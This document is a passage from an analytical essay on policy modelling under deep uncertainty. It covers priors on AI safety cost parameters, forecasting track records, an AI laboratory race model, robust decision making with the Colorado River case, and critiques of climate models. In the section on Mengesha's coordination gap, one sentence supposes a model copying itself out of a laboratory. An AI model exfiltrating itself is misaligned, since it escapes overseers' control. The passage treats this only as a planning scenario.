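| Probability spread evenly over | $F(x)$ | Chance that $\kappa$ is below 1 | Chance of backfiring |
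|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$ | $(x-0.5)/1.5$ | 33% | 24% |
| $\ln\kappa$ | $\ln(2x)/\ln 4$ | 50% | 35% |
| $1/\kappa$ | $(2-1/x)/1.5$ | 67% | 45% |

The first and last analysts use the same model and the same range, and neither uses any facts about AI firms, yet the last analyst's estimated chance of backfiring is almost twice as high. Running more simulations would make each percentage more precise but would not bring the two estimates closer together.

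The choice of prior can also reverse the decision. In the example of the bill, suppose $\kappa$ can take any value between 0.5 and 2 and revenue is still shared equally. The rule gives a safety level of 0.55 for every such $\kappa$. Without the rule, expected safety is 0.48 under a uniform prior on $\kappa$, 0.52 under a uniform prior on $\log \kappa$ and 0.56 under a uniform prior on $1/\kappa$. A legislature that wanted the highest expected safety would pass the bill under the first two priors and reject it under the third.

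### Bayesian replies

A Bayesian can answer that we should not use a prior representing ignorance when someone has relevant knowledge. The table shows how the three priors differ. Spreading probability evenly over $\kappa$ implies a two-thirds chance that safety work costs the developer more than the deployer, while spreading it evenly over $1/\kappa$ implies a one-third chance. Engineers who have worked at both kinds of firm may well have an informed opinion about which firm's costs are higher.

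Engineers may also disagree about $\kappa$. Suppose one is sure that it is between 0.5 and 1, another is sure that it is between 1 and 2, and each considers every value in their range equally likely. The first would then put the probability that the standard at 80 percent of the unregulated level backfires at 56 percent, and the second would put it at 8 percent. Averaging their distributions gives 32 percent, which neither believes, so the analyst should publish the separate results too.

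Another reply is to try several priors and report whether the decision stays the same. The advice to drop the standard at 80 percent of the unregulated level holds under all three priors in the table. The advice on the bill depends on the prior, and a legislator should know that before voting.

Some Bayesians go further and use a set of priors, made up of every distribution that fits the assumptions they will defend. Suppose a regulator keeps the even spread for $\delta$ but assumes only that $\kappa$ is between 0.5 and 2, is independent of $\delta$, and has a one-third to two-thirds chance of being below 1. The chance of backfiring could then be anywhere from 11 to 67 percent. The lowest figure comes from a prior that puts a one-third chance on values just below 1 and the rest on 2, and the highest from one that puts two-thirds on 0.5 and the rest on 1. This range is much wider than 24 to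 45 percent, so trying a few convenient priors can make a result look more secure than it is. Using a set of priors also brings the Bayesian close to Manski's position, because the regulator again has a range and needs a further rule for choosing a policy when the best choice depends on which prior is used.

### How expert forecasts about AI have fared

Many forecasts about AI are now old enough to check, which gives some evidence of how much to trust elicited probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. The 169 participants included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters (generalists with an unusually good record of prediction). On four questions about AI, including three about benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), superforecasters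 gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts gave 24.6 percent. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's comparisons from 2026 show the same pattern. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the median expert, surveyed in late 2025, expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent. The set changes over time, and a reader pointed out that it contained only 15 problems, so the difference is about three problems.

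The experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected that by the end of the year AI systems would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

The errors go in both directions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On its own FrontierMath benchmark of very hard maths problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. Forecasters underestimated progress on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench by 20 points. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.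 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd sits on the institute's panel and says his own benchmark forecasts were also too low.

The forecasting record gives modellers reason to doubt priors that make AI progress slow, and to start from the recent trend. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple algorithm that extrapolated the trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports asking several people.

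The record is much less informative about the parameters in policy models. A revenue split or a ratio of safety costs has no public trend to extrapolate. Forecasters can score a benchmark prediction within a year or two, but nobody can score an estimate of the chance of catastrophe that way. The tournament's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to decide whose long-range risk estimates to trust, but that accuracy had almost no correlation with the risk estimates. People who underestimated how fast AI systems would improve did not necessarily underestimate the danger, which also depends on how well safety work keeps up.

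Policy parameters also tend to be conditional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI progress is to speed up enough to fit the progress of 2018 to 2024 into two years. AI experts gave a median of 20 percent and superforecasters 8 percent. The estimate, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18 percent in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. A race modeller could use such answers, but only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters took part, according to METR (2025), which ran the pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. With so few participants, replacing one or two could have changed either median.

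The parameter in a policy model is the effect of a law, so the answer to a conditional question may not be what a regulator needs. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains, "if this happens, how likely is that?" is a different question from whether the first event would cause the second. Forecasters might correctly expect more AI incidents in states that pass safety laws, simply because states with more incidents are more likely to pass them.

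### A calibrated race model

Judgements of this kind enter a published result in Gan's November 2026 paper on the race between AI laboratories. Gan calibrates the model by choosing parameter values that make it match selected facts or plausible magnitudes. The magnitudes describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates.

| Input | Value | Basis | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project | Below about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race |
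| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project | At 25%, a common rule reduces the chance by 21 points instead of 69 |
| Chance of catastrophe with a safety regime | 40% | AI Futures Project | Above about 49%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race |
| Computing power racing laboratories spend on research | 50% | Imposed | At 25%, the chance of catastrophe is 66% |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Assumed | At 25%, the chance of catastrophe is 49% |
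| Value of a head start | 0.075 per month | Fitted | At half the value, the race takes 29 months |

The last input determines how much an early arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize. At 0.075 per month, being a year ahead multiplies the odds against a rival by about 2.5. Gan did not get this number from market data. In the model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by more than

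$$Nr + m(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $m$ the value of a head start and $\pi$ the prize's share. At the assumed racing speed, a month of delay reduces the hazard by 8.3 percentage points. With three laboratories and a discount rate of 0.25 percent, the first term comes to only 0.75. Gan therefore chose $m$ so that the second term would supply the other 7.5. A common rule for all the laboratories has a threshold of just $r$, and the contest for the prize accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the two thresholds. Gan acknowledges that the assumed racing speed largely fixes that percentage.

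In the 75 percent case, removing the contest eliminates more than 90 percent of the extra risk, but only if the contest is removed first. Laboratories also race because each one ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. If that cause is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the extra risk, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. In the 25 percent case the average is 44 percent, so the ignored danger becomes the larger cause. Deciding which cause matters more therefore requires a judgement about the chance of catastrophe.

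Gan takes the 25 percent from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, below the 11.8 percent at which the model stops reproducing the assumed race. Gan argues that the right figure should be higher than these general estimates because the model supposes that laboratories are already racing at full speed. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much higher the figure should be. The 18 months raises a similar difficulty, because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months, and some are below the 13 months that the fit requires.

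A Bayesian could put weights on Gan's two cases. With equal weights, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 45 percentage points on average. With only a tenth of the weight on the 75 percent case, it reduces the chance by 26 points. The benefit is large under either weighting if safety knowledge accumulates with time, as the model assumes. If it didn't, laboratories wouldn't slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The 69-month figure also comes from an extreme policy, in which laboratories devote 0.06 percent of their computing power to research. If the rule could delay completion by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 47 percent.

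Even the direction of one effect depends on the assumed size of the prize. When one of three laboratories slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times the value each laboratory keeps without winning, and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. Gan's assumption about the prize makes it exactly three times that value.

The conclusion that the White House Accord will not slow the race does not depend on these numbers, because the accord leaves the threshold for accepting delay unchanged. If the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The laboratories would also race harder, raising research from 50 to 75 percent, which would leave no computing power for customers. The model allows this because revenue from customers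 does not count in the laboratories' payoffs. Real laboratories need that revenue, and if they had to take the computing power for extra safety work from research, the accord could slow them. Changing the priors on Gan's parameters would not reveal this possibility, because leaving out revenue is a structural assumption.

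## Testing policies against many possible futures

A Bayesian has to put probabilities on the possibilities before comparing policies. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, who worked together at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, start with a proposed policy instead. They run a model of it under thousands of different assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. Legislators who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe may still agree on where a bill is weak and how to fix it.

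### Models that do not predict

In the early 1980s, RAND was building detailed computer simulations of combat. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and Britain sent a task force, colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and there was time for the analysis before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined because they thought their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered how a model could provide useful insight if nobody trusted its predictions.

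In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes distinguished two kinds of model. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system, and once researchers have validated it, they can experiment on the model instead of the system. Researchers use an exploratory model to work out what would follow from different sets of assumptions, without treating any one set as correct. They need exploratory models when missing data or competing theories prevent them from validating any single model.

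An analyst learns little from a single run of an exploratory model, since it only works out the consequences of one guess, but can learn much more from many runs chosen to answer a question. One run in which a policy fails refutes the claim that the policy always works in the model, and a few thousand runs can show which assumptions the failures have in common.

The AI models discussed so far are all exploratory in Bankes's sense, because nobody has validated them against a real market or a real race. Quoting Gan's figure of 69 months under a common rule as a forecast treats an exploratory model as a consolidative one.

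### The steps of robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out robust decision making (RDM) in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts first meet with the people who will make the decision or be affected by it. Together they list the uncertainties that the decision makers can't control, the policies they could adopt, the relationships that connect policies to results (usually expressed as a computer model), and the measures of success.

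The backfiring model can illustrate this. The uncertainties are again the developer's revenue share $\delta$ (0.2 to 0.5) and the cost ratio $\kappa$ (0.5 to 2), with the other parameters set to 1. The policies are to do nothing, to require the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.55, or to require 0.75. The relationships are Laufer and colleagues' equations. The two measures of success are whether the product reaches at least 0.55 without becoming less safe than before, and whether the deployer still makes a profit.

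The computer now draws a large number of futures, each a combination of $\delta$ and $\kappa$, and runs every policy in every future. Within these ranges, the lower edge of the backfiring band is never above 0.5, so a standard of 0.55 makes the product less safe whenever the unregulated level is above 0.55. This happens when

$$\kappa < \frac{\delta}{\delta + 0.1}.$$

If the futures are spread evenly over the two ranges, the standard backfires in about 18 percent of them.

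A Monte Carlo analyst would report that percentage as the probability of backfiring. RDM analysts use it as a starting point and look for what the failures have in common. The decision makers then revise the policy, perhaps add futures they had overlooked, and run everything again. They stop when they have a policy they can accept, or when they realise none of their options is good enough.

The aim of this testing is to find a robust policy, one that does acceptably well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, even if it is the best choice in few of them. Different ways of scoring robustness can rank the same policies differently.

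### Finding where a policy fails

An analyst can plot the failures and see where they lie when there are two uncertain parameters, but not when there are thirty, so RDM analysts use an algorithm to search for a simple description of the failures. They call this search scenario discovery. A common choice of algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

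PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice off each end of each parameter's range, and makes the cut that leaves a box with the highest proportion of failures. It then repeats this with the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each cut removes only a few percent of the futures, so one bad cut has little effect. It can also add slices back at the end if that improves the box. This produces a series of smaller and smaller boxes, and the analyst picks one.

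Analysts judge a box by its coverage, the share of all failures that lie inside it, and its density, the share of futures inside it that are failures. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and PRIM finds a box of 180 futures that contains 150 of the failures. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75 percent, and its density is 150/180, or about 83 percent. If a decision maker could rule out the conditions in the box, 820 futures would remain, and the policy would fail in 50 of them, or about 6 percent, compared with 20 percent of the original 1,000.

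Cutting further usually raises density and lowers coverage. In the backfiring example, the failures with a standard of 0.55 are concentrated where $\kappa$ is low:

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$ below 0.8 | 98% | 88% |
| $\kappa$ below 0.7 | 74% | 99% |

From either box, a legislator would learn that this standard is dangerous mainly when safety work is clearly cheaper for the developer than for the deployer. The revenue share hardly matters within these ranges, so a regulator who can fund only one study should study the costs of safety work rather than contracts.

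A box must also be simple enough to guide a discussion. Two or three parameters are few enough, but twelve are probably too many. Each side of a box limits a single parameter, so PRIM describes some failures badly. If a policy failed whenever two parameters were nearly equal, the failures would lie along a diagonal, and the analyst would have to define the ratio of the two parameters as a new parameter before running the search.

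### Plans that change

Once the analysts know where a policy fails, they can often improve it by letting it respond to events. An adaptive plan consists of actions to take now, signposts to monitor, and further actions that begin when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger. The idea draws heavily on a method that RAND developed for the US Army after the Cold War. Planners listed the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were false, then asked which of them might prove false during the plan's lifetime and what would give early warning.

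For the AI standard, the natural signpost is the safety of products before the law takes effect. The regulator could announce a standard of 0.55, measure safety before enforcing it, and raise the standard to the measured level if that is higher. The table compares this plan with the fixed policies across evenly spread futures, assuming the measurement is perfect.

| Policy | Product reaches 0.55 and is no less safe than before | Deployer still makes a profit |
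|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18% of futures | 100% |
| Standard of 0.55 | 82% | 83% |
| Standard of 0.75 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.55, or the measured level if higher | 100% | 79% |

The adaptive plan protects safety as reliably as the strict standard and leaves the deployer with a profit far more often. It also tolerates measurement errors fairly well. If the regulator measured the unregulated level slightly too low, the standard would land just inside the backfiring band, but safety would fall only by the amount of the error. Deliberate manipulation is a bigger threat, because a deployer that knew about the trigger would have a reason to look less safe until the measurement ended. The backfiring model doesn't include that behaviour.

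*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a real case on a similar scale. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, wrote a long-range plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost was at least 20 percent above the original estimate, which happened in about 120 of the futures. The worst results occurred only when three conditions held at once: rainfall fell by 10 percent or more, less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change harmed imported water supplies more than expected.

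Simply reviewing supply and demand every five years, and acting if the gap grew too large, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that added some recycling and storage from the start, which failed in 25 futures. Adopting every proposed measure immediately would have eliminated nearly all the failures, but would have been much harder to carry out.

### The Colorado River

A much larger application of RDM, to the Colorado River, shows both what the method can achieve and its limits. The river supplies nearly 40 million people. A 1922 compact divides its water between four upstream and three downstream states, giving each group 7.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). In 2010, the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, began a joint study of the next fifty years.

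The study created 23,508 futures by combining river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs operate. The flows came from historical measurements, reconstructions of the ancient climate and climate models. The Bureau's model then simulated the river and 12 reservoirs month by month to 2060. The analysts focused on two goals: delivering enough water from the upper to the lower basin, and keeping the surface of Lake Mead, the main downstream reservoir, above 1,000 feet.

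Scenario discovery showed that the lower basin was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought also averaged below 13 million. Such conditions were already in the historical record, so even someone who distrusted climate models had a reason to prepare for them. The upper basin was vulnerable mainly to a decline in flow that appeared only in the climate projections.

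The participants put together four portfolios of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation on farms. The simulation treated each portfolio as an adaptive plan. Every year, a simulated manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years, and started the next measure on the list if these fell below set thresholds. When flows declined, the two portfolios that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A portfolio that put more weight on the environment cost about $5 billion a year but left the lake critically low more often.

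In follow-up work, Evan Bloom (2015) varied the triggers. More sensitive triggers meant fewer failures but higher costs, so the right setting depended on how much risk a planner would accept. Bloom also found that a planner who put the chance of a severe decline in flow at about 30 percent or more would have reason to conclude that the measures on the list would probably not be enough, and that the basin would need something more drastic, such as water markets or new pricing.

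The states and the Bureau went ahead with measures that looked worthwhile in most futures. But the river kept shrinking, and the rules for sharing shortages were due to expire at the end of 2026. When the Bureau compared possible replacements, it again looked for the flows in which each option would meet its goals and those in which it would fail, as the Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains. For the final comparison, the analysts simulated each option on 400 different sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026). The *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) warned that even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs in the driest futures.

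The states did not agree on who should take the cuts. They missed a federal deadline in February, and by the summer the two main reservoirs together held less water than at any time since 1957, as KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reported. In August the Department of the Interior imposed its own framework, which limits the releases and shortages the government may order until 2036. The government will issue detailed rules within those limits every two years. The first rules cut the lower basin's annual use by 1.25 million acre-feet. Nevada sued within days, arguing among other things that the department had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives, according to the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026).

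The framework's short-term rules make it look much like an adaptive plan, but the failed negotiations were also a good reason to keep the rules short-term. RDM helped the states agree on what could go wrong, but not on who should bear the burden. Similarly, laboratories in an AI race may agree on the conditions for a disaster but still disagree about which of them should slow down.

### RDM in AI governance

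In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) makes the general case for these methods in a period of rapid change. He argues that expert predictions can undermine trust when everyone is bound to be surprised, and that analysts should use several models and look for policies that perform well across them.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha (2026) applies the idea to AI companies. Mengesha points out that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already contain triggers, such as a capability level at which a model needs stricter safeguards. But the triggers are internal to each company and cover one type of hazard at a time. It is unclear who would do what if, say, a model copied itself out of a laboratory but could not improve itself any further.

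Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps in the plans and conflicts between them before a crisis. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

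*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM for a different choice, that of which capabilities governments should fund to prepare for an AI crisis. Everything they might need would cost far more than they can afford. The paper suggests giving priority to capabilities that would be useful in many futures and to cheap protection against the worst ones, and reviewing these choices whenever conditions cross an agreed signpost.

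These are mainly recommendations, and completed applications are hard to find. In a 2026 online proposal for a consultancy that would do exploratory modelling for AI think tanks, the writer knew of nobody doing such work in AI governance. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes one of the closest exercises, which used simulations of conditions ranging from degraded to reliable AI to test rules for how much decision-making authority an organisation should give an AI system. The main rule reduced the system's authority when its performance got worse and restored it as the evidence improved. But the rule works by updating probabilities, so the exercise is closer to Bayesian methods than to RDM, and it concerns management within an organisation, not public regulation.

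Laufer and colleagues' grid of 49,686 games is also close to one step of RDM. An RDM analyst could vary the costs as well, then use much the same code to look for a pair of standards that rarely backfires.

The lack of a trusted model is probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of computing power. The Colorado study used a detailed simulation that the Bureau already relied on for planning, and a long record of river flows. RDM doesn't require the right parameter values, but the model must include whatever would make the policy fail. Gan's model, for instance, leaves out the laboratories' need for revenue, so running it more times would not show the effect of that need. Analysts can reduce this problem by testing a policy in several models and treating the choice of model as one more uncertainty, and there are at least enough models of AI races to start doing this.

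### Who chooses the ranges?

Critics can object that RDM still depends on guesswork, because somebody has to choose the parameter ranges. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports that some experts complained that the draft options for the river assumed more water than climate change would leave. If the sample leaves out the driest futures, no algorithm will find the failures that occur in them.

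The ranges modellers choose can also determine which inputs seem important. Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025), in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, tested energy policies in thousands of scenarios. One input was how much the value of solar and wind power falls as their market share grows. Solar panels, for instance, all generate at the same time, which pushes down the price. Burton and colleagues had little evidence from outside Europe and the United States, so they set wide ranges by judgement. For solar power, the loss of value from a 1 percent increase in market share ran from 0.2 to 3.3 percent. This input was one of the largest sources of uncertainty in the global results, which must partly reflect the width of the ranges.

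An RDM analyst would reply that a wide range at least avoids false confidence, and that anyone who thinks it is too narrow can extend it and run the model again. The analyst can also search for futures that would overturn the conclusion, as David Robalino and Lempert did in a study of climate policy published in 2000. Using 1,611 futures, they had found that a carbon tax combined with technology subsidies was more robust than a tax alone. They then used an algorithm to search for counterexamples among the parameters they had not yet examined. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

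The same objection applies to the line between success and failure. If the regulator in the AI example tolerated a fall in safety of up to 0.05, the standard of 0.55 would fail in about 8 percent of futures instead of 18 percent. The reply is stronger here because how much loss to tolerate is a question of values, which the people responsible should decide, as the Inland Empire agency did. The analysts can still repeat the test with several lines to see whether the policy's weaknesses change.

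### Counting futures

Counting that a plan fails in 25 of the 200 futures instead of 120 treats all the futures as equally likely, or at least equally important. This amounts to a uniform prior, which nobody has defended.

This objection is right about the counts. In the AI example, spreading the futures evenly over $1/\kappa$ instead of $\kappa$ raises the share in which the standard of 0.55 backfires from 18 to 46 percent. But the conditions for failure hardly change. For the box with $\kappa$ below 0.8, coverage rises from 98 to 99 percent and density from 88 to 91 percent. The advice to find out whether safety work is cheaper for the developer still holds under the new prior, but a ranking of policies by their number of failures might not.

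Analysts can avoid counting altogether by showing decision makers which beliefs would favour which policy. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND ran a model with 17 uncertain parameters and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. Nobody could estimate the second, but the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed it would be zero and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND's chart showed that the guarantee would save them money at almost any other value. Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert and colleagues believe the analysis contributed significantly to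 the debate.

That worked well because one policy was better across most of the chart. When each of two policies is better over a large area, the chart shows what the disagreement is about but doesn't resolve it.

### Signposts that appear too late

An adaptive plan is useful only if the warning leaves enough time to act, so monitoring does not help if the first clear sign of a danger is the catastrophe itself. Bloom simulated a planner who initially gave a severe decline of the Colorado River a 25 percent chance and then observed a river that was in severe decline. By 2040, the planner had ruled out the mild futures but still wasn't sure how bad the decline would be. AI could change much faster than a river, and companies and governments have reasons to keep the most informative signs secret.

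An earlier trigger also has drawbacks. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months and a regulator needs a year to respond. The capability will double three times during the response, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time could be anything from three to six months, a trigger that is safe in every case must be set at one sixteenth. Companies would object in the slowest case, because the regulator would act two years before the danger arrived, a year earlier than necessary.

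Analysts using RDM can at least test this in advance by including the signpost's delay among the uncertainties and seeing how often the plan reacts too late. If it often does, more of the protection has to be in place from the start. The Inland Empire agency chose extra recycling and storage for a similar reason, even though monitoring alone would have prevented most of the failures.

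## The case against relying on such models

Even robust decision making needs a model, and some critics think relying on models is the mistake. If nobody has a tested theory of how AI development leads to disaster, running untested equations thousands of times may teach us little about the world. This criticism is best developed in climate economics, where economists have worked with unmeasured parameters for more than thirty years and the US government has used their models to evaluate policy.

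### Pindyck's criticism of climate models

An integrated assessment model combines a climate model with an economic model. Economists use it mainly to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck (2013) concluded that we learn "very little" from these models.

His main evidence was a disagreement between two economists. William Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon at about $20 a ton or less, while Nicholas Stern's results implied more than $200. According to Pindyck, each would have come close to the other's answer if he had used the other's inputs. The most important input is the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones:

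$$R = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate of time preference (how much less we value people's welfare because they live later), $\eta$ is aversion to risk and inequality, and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption. With growth of 2 percent, Nordhaus's choices of $\delta = 1.5$ percent and $\eta = 2$ give a discount rate of 5.5 percent. Stern set $\delta$ close to zero on ethical grounds and $\eta$ at 1, which gives 2 percent. A loss of $100 a century from now is worth about 47 cents today at Nordhaus's rate and about $14 at Stern's. Market data can't settle which rate is right, because the disagreement is partly about what we owe to future generations. A US government working group chose 3 percent as a middle value and arrived at $21 a ton, later raised to $33.

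Pindyck's second parameter is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It equals $\lambda_0/(1-f)$, where $\lambda_0$ is the warming without feedbacks and $f$ is the combined strength of the feedbacks. If $\lambda_0$ is 1.2 degrees, raising $f$ from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the warming from 3 to 6 degrees, and raising it to 0.9 doubles the warming again, to 12 degrees. Even modest uncertainty about feedbacks therefore makes the predicted temperature very uncertain.

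He is harshest about the damage function, which translates warming into lost output. Nordhaus's model multiplies output by

$$L(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \pi_1 T + \pi_2 T^2},$$

where $T$ is the warming in degrees. Pindyck calls such functions "completely made up", because neither theory nor data determines their form or the values of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Modellers choose values that give small losses for small warming. For example, Nordhaus cited a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that put the loss from 4 degrees of warming at 1 to 5 percent of output, but the panel had taken those figures from a survey of several such models.

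The choice of function has the largest effect on predictions about severe warming, which are the ones that matter most. If we set $\pi_1$ to zero and choose $\pi_2$ so that 4 degrees of warming reduces output by 4 percent, 6 degrees reduces it by 9 percent. Replacing the square with a cube, and fitting it to the same point, raises the loss at 6 degrees to 12 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman suggested an extra term that would raise it to 50 percent. There is also evidence that warming reduces the growth of output and not just its level, and a loss of only 0.2 percentage points of growth a year would leave output 18 percent lower after a century.

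Two years later, in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) rejected the suggestion that modellers could solve the problem by putting probability distributions on the parameters. He had tried three plausible distributions of warming with the same mean and variance, and they gave very different estimates of how much avoiding the warming was worth. He also argued that large computer models give a "veneer of scientific legitimacy" to what is really the modeller's opinion. Policymakers can't easily find that opinion among dozens of equations.

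### Which points apply to AI

Pindyck's complaint that a modeller can obtain "almost any result" applies to many numerical forecasts about AI. Gan's common rule lowers risk by 69 percentage points under one assumed chance of catastrophe and by 21 under another. In the backfiring model, a deployer-only standard of 0.55 makes the product safer at some costs and less safe at others, so supporters and opponents of the standard can each choose costs that favour their side.

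But neither of them can choose parameter values for which a deployer-only standard below the unregulated level makes the product safer. To get that result, a modeller would have to change a structural assumption, which readers would notice more easily than a different value of $\kappa$.

The discount rate is less of a problem in races that last months or years than in climate policy. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories demand a reduction in hazard of 8.25 percentage points for a month's delay when the monthly rate is 0.25 percent, and 9 points when it is 0.5 percent. But doubling the rate also doubles the threshold in the common rule, so Gan's estimate of how slowly coordinated laboratories would go is open to the same objection as the social cost of carbon.

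The criticism of the damage function applies more strongly to AI. Climate modellers can use physics to connect emissions with temperature, even if they know little about the economic effects. Modellers of AI races have no comparable science connecting the speed of development with the chance of disaster, and they have never observed the loss a disaster would cause. They each assume a hazard function because the model needs one.

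False authority is a smaller problem in one respect, because the AI models are usually short enough for a patient reader to check. The backfiring model's two profit functions fit on one line. But Gizmodo's headline about it presented a result showing that something can happen as a general rule, so people who read only the headline can still misuse a short model.

### A fish pond with slightly wrong equations

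Pindyck mostly criticises bad inputs. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that a model with perfect inputs can also fail if its equations have the wrong form. No choice of parameter values can correct this problem, which is called structural model error.

They imagined an apprentice who predicts the number of fish in a pond. Let $\rho$ be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and write $u = \rho(1-\rho)$. The apprentice believes that next week's density will be $4u$. With the size of error that Frigg and colleagues chose, the true law simplifies to

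$$3.92u + 0.32u^2.$$

The two predictions for the following week never differ by more than 0.005. The apprentice would probably consider the model excellent. But each week's density determines the next, so the errors can build up. If both versions start at exactly 0.3, they develop as follows:

| Week | Apprentice's model | True law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
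| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

Small errors in the starting point can grow in this way (the butterfly effect), so forecasters start from many possible values and forecast probabilities. Frigg and colleagues tested whether this also protects against a structural error. They ran 1,024 starting points through both laws, and after eight weeks the two sets of predictions hardly overlapped. When they repeated the test with 2,048 different sets of starting points, the apprentice's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as misleading as in the first trial.

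In another experiment, the apprentice opened a casino and offered odds based on his four-week forecasts, which looked fairly accurate. Nine gamblers who knew no more than he did each bet a tenth of their money on events in a particular range of probabilities. After 2,500 rounds, seven had multiplied their money at least tenfold. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game for all 2,048 sets. Every casino went bankrupt within 40 rounds.

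### How general is the problem?

Frigg and colleagues think many nonlinear models have this weakness, known as the hawkmoth effect. They cite mathematical work on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its behaviour only a little, and they note that many systems fail this condition. They want anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model to show first that it is stable. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that unstable models generally produce bad probabilities.

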